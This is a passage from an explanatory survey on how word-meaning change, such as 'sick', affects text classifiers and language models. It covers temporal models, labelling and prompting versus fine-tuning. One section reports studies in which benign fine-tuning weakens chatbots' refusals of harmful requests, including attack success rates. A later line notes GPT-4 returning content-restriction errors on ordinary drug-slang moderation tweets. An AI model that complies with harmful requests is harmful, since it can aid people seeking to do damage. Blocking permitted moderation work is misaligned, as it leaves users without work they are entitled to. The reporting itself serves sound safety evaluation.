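Duderstadt and Helm (2026) built such a model, TLM-1, in *A Model of the Language Process*. They started with an existing transformer with 400 million weights, added one date token for each year from 1990 to 2019, and trained the model further on about 750 million words of dated American English. During training they hid the date 90% of the time and also hid short runs of words, so the model had to learn both to date a text from its words and to use the date to help predict words.

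The date tokens alone weren't enough. When Duderstadt and Helm had TLM-1 complete "President ___ made a speech today", it preferred "Obama" for every year, probably because of what the original transformer had learned before they added dates. They corrected this with Bayes' rule:

P(F|C,T) = P(F|C) × P(T|F,C) / P(T|C)

F is the missing word, C is the rest of the sentence, and T is the year. The researchers replaced P(F|C), the word's probability regardless of the year, with equal probabilities for the four most likely names. The result then depended only on how well each name fitted the year, and the model matched the presidents to their terms. A developer who adds dates to a classifier's input should check that changing only the date can change the label.

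TLM-1 can also detect changed words. Duderstadt and Helm hid a word in a sample of sentences and compared the substitutes that the model proposed for different periods. On a scale of how clearly the periods separate, the median was about 0.2 for 50 words with new senses, including "lit", "slay" and "fire", and about 0.02 for the number words "one" to "twenty". Number words are an easy comparison because neither their meanings nor the words around them change much. The researchers didn't test whether the dates improve sentiment labels.

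Rosin and Radinsky (2022), in *Temporal Attention for Language Models*, put the date into the attention calculation instead of the text. Ordinary attention computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Q and K are representations of the tokens that determine how much each token attends to each other one, V holds the information they pass on, and d is the length of each representation in Q and K. Temporal attention inserts a learned representation of the date, T:

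softmax(Q(TᵀT/‖T‖)Kᵀ/√d)V

The attention between the same words can therefore vary by period. For example, "sick" could depend more on "board" in a recent review than in an old one.

The method ranked 37 English words by how much they had changed, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.52 with human judgements, compared with 0.47 for a model with date tokens. On German words, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.58. These tests covered detecting change, not classification. Several of the English words that the method wrongly ranked as changed have slang uses.

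Dates are most useful to someone who has labelled examples from several periods and still needs to classify texts from all of them. A date can't replace current training texts or show which community a writer belongs to.

### Labels, annotators and repeated tests

Replay and date tokens reduce forgetting, but the developer still has to pay for current labels. For ParsHate, three native speakers labelled every tweet, making 30,000 judgements in total. At half a minute each, that would take 250 hours, not counting any time spent discussing disagreements.

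Choosing texts carefully can help when only a few can be labelled. Alba and colleagues divided each dataset's timeline wherever the trend in the number of texts changed, then labelled the same number of texts from each part. This raised F1 by an average of 2.71 points over random selection. More than three-quarters of the total gain came from the newspaper articles, which had only 2,000 training texts covering thirty years. On the climate tweets, with 10,000 training texts, the gain was 0.4 points. The method uses the number of texts and not their words, so it could miss a change in the use of "sick" that left the number of reviews the same.

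Annotators may read a word in its old sense, and majority voting can make this worse. Suppose 40% of annotators know that "sick" can mean excellent. A single annotator will then label "This board is sick" correctly 40% of the time, but a majority of three will do so only 35% of the time (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³). In ParsHate, annotators agreed least on hateful tweets that relied on cultural or historical references (0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement), mainly because only some annotators recognised the allusions. It helps to record split votes and to recruit annotators who talk like the people whose texts they label. Old texts need the opposite precaution, since young annotators may read the new sense into them.

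After each update, the developer also has to test the old sense, the new sense and the rest of the task. Small losses take many examples to detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the rule that a test will detect a change of 2.8 standard errors 80% of the time. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of reviews that use "sick" in its old sense. By this rule, detecting a fall to 85% would take about 680 such reviews before the update and another 680 after it. Testing both versions on the same reviews usually takes fewer.

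### Can harmless training data weaken safety?

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even if none of the new examples is harmful. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five ordinary datasets. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points.

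Training on general instructions with answers, including programming tasks, weakened refusals in 81 of 90 versions, compared with 3 of 48 for school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. All 3 were versions of one model trained on the mathematics problems. Training a chat model to return sentiment labels is more like training on mathematics or medical questions, so it is probably less risky, though the experiment included no sentiment data. A classifier such as BERT doesn't carry this risk because it only returns labels.

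Kaplan found a similar effect after training models on 6,000 medical questions with correct answers. Llama 3.1's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points. Qwen3.5 can reason step by step before it answers, and its refusal rate fell by 31 points with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the rate fell by nine points, which could be due to chance. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons in advance. Since training on medical exam questions did little harm in the other study, the form of the answers may matter more than their subject.

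The weaker refusals do not seem to come from forgetting what counts as harmful. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal representations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 versions. But at the last token before the answer, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weaker refusals, compared with 87% in the others. This doesn't show that the smaller separation causes the weaker refusals, since a representation can contain information that the model doesn't use.

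Screening the training examples gives limited protection. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity filters miss the examples that weaken a model's safety training, because those examples are harmless in themselves. The experiments in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) used just 100 ordinary instructions. Choosing the ones that conflicted least with the safety training reduced the damage, but attacks still succeeded more than 52% of the time on models where none had succeeded before.

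A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot on new slang should therefore compare its refusals before and after, with reasoning both on and off if the model has that setting. The test also needs enough harmful requests to detect small changes. With 35 requests, Kaplan could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 percentage points. Detecting a five-point change for Llama would take more than 500.

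## Can large language models handle new usage without fine-tuning?

Large language models can often work out a new usage from one informative sentence, even when they can't define the word without context. A developer can also explain the usage in the prompt. Both work less well with small models, and neither helps much when the text gives no clue and nobody has noticed that the usage has changed.

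### What do models know about new words?

For *NEO-BENCH*, Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024) collected 2,505 English words and phrases that emerged around 2020–2023. They found candidates in Reddit comments, news headlines and existing word lists, and used Google search trends to identify many of those that were spreading. The Hatevolution experiment later used some of their sentences.

In one test, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three commercial translation systems translated 100 sentences containing new words into Chinese. They got 34–47% right. When the researchers replaced each new word with a common one that fitted the sentence, the figure rose to 67–73%. The replacements were not exact synonyms, so some of the revised sentences may have been easier to translate for other reasons.

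Knowing a word did not guarantee using it correctly. GPT-4 passed all three of the researchers' knowledge tests on 64 of the 100 words, but it correctly translated only 53% of the sentences containing those words. A model that can define "sick" as "excellent" may still mislabel a review that uses the word this way.

Three benchmarks from 2026 tested newer models. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 new words that lexicographers found in Korean news from 2020 to 2024. The best model, GPT-5.4, chose the correct new word to fill a gap in a sentence 66% of the time. Its definitions scored 7.5 out of 10, compared with an average of 5.9 for all nine models.

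Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, dated 4,271 Korean neologisms by their earliest known use so that they could separate words that appeared before a model's training cutoff from those that appeared after it. They asked 21 models to define words that had appeared since 2020, first from the word alone and then with one example sentence. The table gives the percentage of correct definitions. Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download and run.

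| Model | Word alone, before cutoff | Word alone, after cutoff | With a sentence, before cutoff | With a sentence, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1 | 7.1 | 45.2 | 31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.8 | 11.2 | 62.2 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 57.5 | 19.5 | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.9 | 25.8 | 71.9 | 51.8 |
| Average of 13 commercial models | 34.7 | 11.1 | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| Average of 8 open-weight models | 11.1 | 1.1 | 31.4 | 15.3 |

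These scores probably understate what the models can do. Kim and colleagues ran the reasoning models at their lowest reasoning setting and counted partly correct definitions as wrong. The test with sentences also covered fewer words, so the difference between the columns reflects more than the benefit of the sentence. A cleaner measure uses only words that a model had failed to define. Given one sentence, models correctly defined 39.8% of such words from before the cutoff and 25.8% of those from after it.

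Every model did worse on words that appeared after its training cutoff. Kim and colleagues followed five models year by year and found that each could define only 13–30% of the words even from its own cutoff year. A word that first appears a few months before the cutoff has little time to spread into the training text.

The cutoff is only part of the explanation, because the commercial models also failed to define about two-thirds of the words that predated their cutoffs. Lee and colleagues point out that most of the models they tested came out after most of the words had appeared, and suggest that the words are too rare for models to learn well. A model can also sometimes define a word it has never seen, because the word's parts reveal its meaning.

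### Are new senses harder to learn than new words?

The two Korean benchmarks leave out old words with new senses because it is hard to tell when a new sense became established. The best evidence about training cutoffs therefore doesn't cover words like "sick".

NEO-BENCH includes 217 existing words that have taken on new meanings. One is "ice", used for petrol or diesel cars that occupy charging spots for electric ones. Models gave fewer correct definitions and translations for these words than for newly coined ones, and they tended to use the most common meaning instead. Perplexity was also lower for the existing words, meaning that the models assigned them higher probability in a sentence.

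A larger Chinese benchmark, *CNEO-BENCH* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It tested 18 models on 4,759 expressions, including 1,161 new words and 850 old words with new senses. The phrase for fish farming, for example, now also means keeping several romantic prospects at once. Sixteen of the 18 models defined the new senses better than the new words, and the average difference was about three percentage points. GPT-5.1 scored 55% on new senses and 49% on new words. The best model overall, Kimi-K2.5, correctly defined 68% of all the expressions.

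The two results don't necessarily conflict. Zhao and colleagues did not date their expressions, so the new senses may be older or more common in training text than the new words. How often a sense appears in training text may matter more than whether the word itself is new.

Zhao and colleagues also gave the models four sentences containing the same word and asked which one used the new sense. The five strongest models were right about 96–98% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is encouraging for sentences with helpful context, but the other three sentences all used the standard sense, so a model could pick the odd one out without knowing what the word meant in it.

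### What can models work out from context?

Drug slang is a practical test because many of its words have common, harmless meanings. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tweets from September 2022. "Smack" can mean heroin or a blow, and only 28 of the 5,895 tweets containing it were about opioids. A filter that flags every tweet with the word therefore has an F1 of 0.009 out of 1, while the four models scored between 0.54 and 0.86. On "fenty", which can mean fentanyl or a make-up brand, they scored between 0.82 and 0.97.

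The models may have learned both of these slang terms in training. To imitate slang that was new to them, the researchers took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 about other things, all containing ambiguous slang terms, and replaced each term with the name of a Pokémon, a fictional creature from a game series. Models have already learned many of these names, so the test also gives evidence about how they handle old words with new senses, because they have to override what they learned about the name.

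Before the replacement, the models labelled at least 90% of all the tweets correctly. Afterwards, on average, they still found 59% of the opioid tweets, and 98% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. The rest of the tweet was therefore often enough to reveal the topic.

The 98% precision would be much lower in ordinary use, because half of the test tweets were about opioids. In the test, it meant wrongly flagging about 1% of the other tweets. Among the 5,895 "smack" tweets, a model with these error rates would find about 16 of the 28 relevant ones and wrongly flag about 59 others. This estimate is rough because it rests on about one wrongly flagged tweet per model.

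In *SLANG*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether a phrase's old associations mislead a model. They used 408 phrases that users added to Urban Dictionary after January 2022, later than the stated training cutoff of their GPT-4 version. The model had to explain what each phrase meant, given an example of its use. For a second test, the researchers gave the same phrases entirely different meanings and had GPT-4 write new examples to match.

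Their prompting method, called FOCUS, tries to stop the model from relying on the phrase itself:

1. Ask the model what the phrase means in the example.
2. Hide the phrase and ask what would fit in the gap.
3. Keep the phrase hidden, replace some of the names and things in the example with others, and ask again.
4. Have the model combine the three answers into one explanation.

The table shows the percentage of explanations that a separate program judged similar enough to the correct one.

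| Model and prompt | Real meanings | Altered meanings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct question | 47.2 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 79.3 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4, FOCUS | 88.2 | 84.9 |
| Mistral-7B, direct question | 43.1 | 20.0 |
| Mistral-7B, step-by-step reasoning | 68.5 | 56.2 |
| Mistral-7B, FOCUS | 76.0 | 77.5 |

When the meanings changed, GPT-4's score fell by almost 17 points with step-by-step reasoning and by about three with FOCUS. This suggests that the words in a phrase lead a model to the wrong meaning, and that hiding them helps. When Mei and colleagues removed the second step of FOCUS, GPT-4's score on the real meanings fell from 88.2% to 82.0%.

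The altered test may be easier than real usage, because GPT-4 wrote each example from the new meaning and may have made that meaning unusually clear. FOCUS also depends on helpful context, which the sentence "This board is sick" lacks.

### How can a prompt teach a new meaning?

When the text gives no clue, a developer can add one to the prompt. There are several ways to do this for "sick":

- **A definition**: "In these reviews, 'sick' usually means excellent."
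- **Labelled examples**: a few recent reviews containing "sick", each with its correct label.
- **A retrieved entry**: a program looks up words from the review in a dictionary or a collection of recent texts, then adds what it finds to the prompt. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

Adding a definition or examples of the new usage to the prompt does not change the model's weights. Attention lets the model use that information when it builds its representation of a word such as "sick" in a review. The effect lasts only for that prompt, so the developer has to supply the information again for the next review.

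A definition in the prompt can supply a sense the model has never learned. If the model has learned the sense but underestimates how common it is, a note that about 70% of recent reviews with the word are positive, or that the reviewers are skateboarders, is more useful than a definition.

There is fairly good evidence that example sentences help models define new words. In KoNeoBench, one usage example raised the average score for definitions from 5.9 to 7.2 out of 10 and narrowed the gap between older and newer words. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 on 1,058 expressions that all three had failed to define. The models correctly defined 37–50% of them when given one example sentence and 53–67% when given three. Another language model had written these sentences from the correct definitions, so they may make the meaning clearer than sentences people write.

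There is less evidence on whether giving models definitions helps. Kim and colleagues asked models how Korean words had been formed, such as by blending two words or abbreviating a phrase. Giving commercial models the correct definition raised their accuracy by 10.8 points on words from after the cutoff but only 3.3 points on earlier words. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct. If so, giving a model a new meaning for "sick" would be harder than defining a new word for it. But knowing a word's meaning helps only indirectly in explaining how it was formed, and the two groups contained different words.

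Lee and colleagues recommend retrieval but did not test it. Kim and colleagues found that web search narrowed but did not close the gap between older and newer words.

### When do examples override what a model believes?

Suppose a model behaves as if it had seen N uses of "sick", of which a share q were positive. After n more examples, all positive, its estimate of the positive share is

(qN + n) / (N + n)

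which passes 50% when n is greater than (1 − 2q)N. If q is 6%, nine examples are enough when N is 10, but it takes 881 when N is 1,000. Language models don't count examples this way, and a capable one may recognise a new rule after seeing only a few. The formula still shows why the same prompt could change one model's answer and leave another's unchanged.

Researchers have tested this by reversing the labels of the examples in a prompt, so that praise is labeled "negative" and complaints are labeled "positive". The 2023 paper *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples would do worse than guessing.

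Large models' scores fell well below 50%, so they followed the examples over what they had learned in pretraining. Small models' scores dropped only slightly, which means they mostly kept their old associations. GPT-3 models' scores fell only to about the level of guessing, even when every example had a reversed label. These models had stopped relying on the old association but hadn't adopted the new one. With "sick", a model like this might become less sure of the label without getting it right more often.

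More recently, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning: Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels* (2025) also found that small models cannot learn reversed labels from examples in a prompt. It compares a model's answers without examples to its answers after examples with correct or reversed labels. For sentiment, the reversal swaps positive and negative. For a task with three labels, it replaces each label with the next. Fine-tuning may succeed where such prompts fail. In the earlier news experiment by Roychowdhury and colleagues, a classifier learned mostly reversed labels from 1,000 examples.

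How well a model handles reversed labels only partly predicts how well it will handle changed words. Reversed labels are harder in one way, because the model has to call praise "negative", which contradicts the label's meaning. When "sick" becomes praise, "positive" and "negative" keep their meanings. But reversed labels are also easier, because one rule covers every text. With "sick", the model has to make an exception for a single word, and only when the writer uses it in the new sense.

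### Prompts compared with weight updates

A developer can also keep adding to a prompt as the world changes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares this with updating the weights. Most of its experiments use Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion weights, and they cover eight methods:

- **GEPA and ACE** leave the weights alone. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the instructions in the prompt, and ACE keeps a list of notes that it adds to and edits.
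- **SFT and SDFT** train on correct answers. SFT is ordinary fine-tuning, while SDFT also keeps the model close to its own earlier answers.
- **GRPO and SDPO** are forms of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training favours the better ones.
- **Cartridges and In-place TTT** compress new information into small added components or temporary weight changes.

The paper distinguishes change across space, when a model moves to a new subject, from change over time, when the task stays the same but the data changes. Change over time includes facts that are replaced, slow trends, and changes that the model itself causes.

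| Type of change | Test | Methods that did well | Methods that did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subjects | Using tools, then finance, then biology | SDFT ended at or above its starting score on all three | GEPA lost almost all of its gain in finance |
| Replaced facts | Wikipedia edits from November 2025 to February 2026 | GEPA scored highest on new facts, and GRPO improved with less harm to old ones | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell by half |
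| Slow, noisy trends | Predicting share prices from company reports, 2015–2020 | SDFT and Cartridges did best on later years | GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on later years |
| The model's own actions | Chains of tasks in an email program | ACE and SFT both improved on an untrained model | All methods did worse on longer chains |

The paper concludes that online reinforcement learning adapts best to changed facts, but this depends on how much weight one gives to unchanged facts. GEPA learned the new facts best, with an F1 of 0.24 out of 1 in the last period, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. All these scores are low, and the ranking of methods might differ with larger models.

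None of these tests involved word meanings, and the change in "sick" doesn't clearly match any one type of change they covered. The model has to update one association and leave the rest alone, as it would for a replaced fact, but the change is gradual, like a slow trend, and the evidence is mixed because both senses remain in use. SDFT was among the best methods for slow trends and one of the worst for replaced facts, so the results don't identify a single best method for "sick".

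These results do show that a prompt can cause something like forgetting. GEPA could rewrite the whole prompt, and it was not shown the unchanged facts during the rewrite. A developer can reduce this risk by adding the note about "sick" only when a review contains the word, so that other reviews get the same prompt as before.

### Changing the predictions but not the weights

A model can also adapt at the moment it chooses its next word. Abu-Shaira and Shi (2026), in *Online Domain-aware LLM Decoding for Continual Domain Evolution*, store recent text in a prefix tree, a structure that records which words have followed which sequences. Each possible next word gets a score based on how often it has followed the current sequence, how recently, and how much of the sequence matches. The method turns these scores into probabilities and mixes them with the language model's own:

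q(y) = γ × q_LM(y) + (1 − γ) × q_tree(y)

Here y is a possible next word. The weight γ is higher when the model is confident and lower when the tree is confident. It is also lower when the two strongly disagree.

Suppose a phone company has replaced its 4G plan with a 5G one. After "activate your plan", the model gives "4G" a probability of 0.80 and "5G" 0.15. The tree, which contains recent messages, gives "5G" 0.80 and "4G" 0.20. If γ, the weight on the model's probability, is 0.4, then "5G" gets 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.54 and "4G" gets 0.44, so the model writes "5G".

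Abu-Shaira and Shi tested this on customer-service answers in which they had changed the product and service names. They used GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, which they fine-tuned once beforehand. After a sudden change, the similarity between the model's answers and the correct ones rose from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Exact matches rose from none to only 9.6% of answers. The alternatives they tested had no access to the new names, so the results show that recent text helps, but not that this method uses it better than retrieval would.

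The method suits new names better than new meanings. It can make a chatbot write "5G", but it doesn't change how the model interprets words in its input. To correct the label for "This board is sick", the tree would need labelled reviews. It would still match only word sequences it had already stored, so it might miss a different sentence that uses "sick" in the same new sense.

### Where fine-tuning still has the advantage

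Running a large model on every text can be expensive, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that the cost of commercial models may be prohibitive. They ran only GPT-4 on all the tweets containing "lean" because there were more than 57,000 of them. Filtering the texts with a word list first reduces the cost but misses slang that isn't on the list. FOCUS adds to the cost because it involves asking the model several questions about each phrase.

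Adding definitions to prompts need not cost much. If a company classifies 10 million reviews, including 500 tokens of notes on changed words in every prompt adds 5 billion tokens. If the notes cover only "sick", which appears in 0.5% of reviews, including them only for those reviews adds 25 million. Running the large language model costs more than adding the definitions, and a small fine-tuned classifier could do the same job.

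Small models also benefit less from prompts. The reversed examples had little effect on their answers. The open-weight models in KoAGE, many of them small, defined only 15% of words that appeared after their training cutoffs, even with a sentence to help. A classifier such as BERT is not trained to follow instructions, so putting a definition before the review may not help. A developer has to change the model's weights to teach it a new usage.

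Prompts and dictionaries also require someone to notice the change. A program can detect an unfamiliar spelling such as "doomscrolling" and look it up, although only 44% of the NEO-BENCH words were in Urban Dictionary when Zheng and colleagues checked. The same check would not flag "sick", because its spelling is familiar. Fine-tuning on a large enough random sample of newly labelled reviews can correct the association without anyone identifying the word.

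Finally, a fine-tuned classifier is more consistent than a chatbot. With fixed weights and settings, it gives the same review the same label every time, whereas chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. When Kim and colleagues reran four models with this randomness minimized, the overall scores changed by at most 3.6 points, but the verdict on an individual word changed in 12–21% of cases. A company that reports a monthly average might therefore miss changes that users would notice, such as the same post being removed one day and allowed the next.

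Commercial providers can also refuse to process a text or withdraw a model. GPT-4 returned a content-restriction error for 267 of the 5,895 "smack" tweets, which would be a nuisance in a moderation system. GPT-5 returned no such errors. Kim and colleagues could not compare older and newer models from Anthropic and Google because both companies had retired their pre-2025 models. A developer who has adjusted a prompt for a retired model has to test it again on the replacement.
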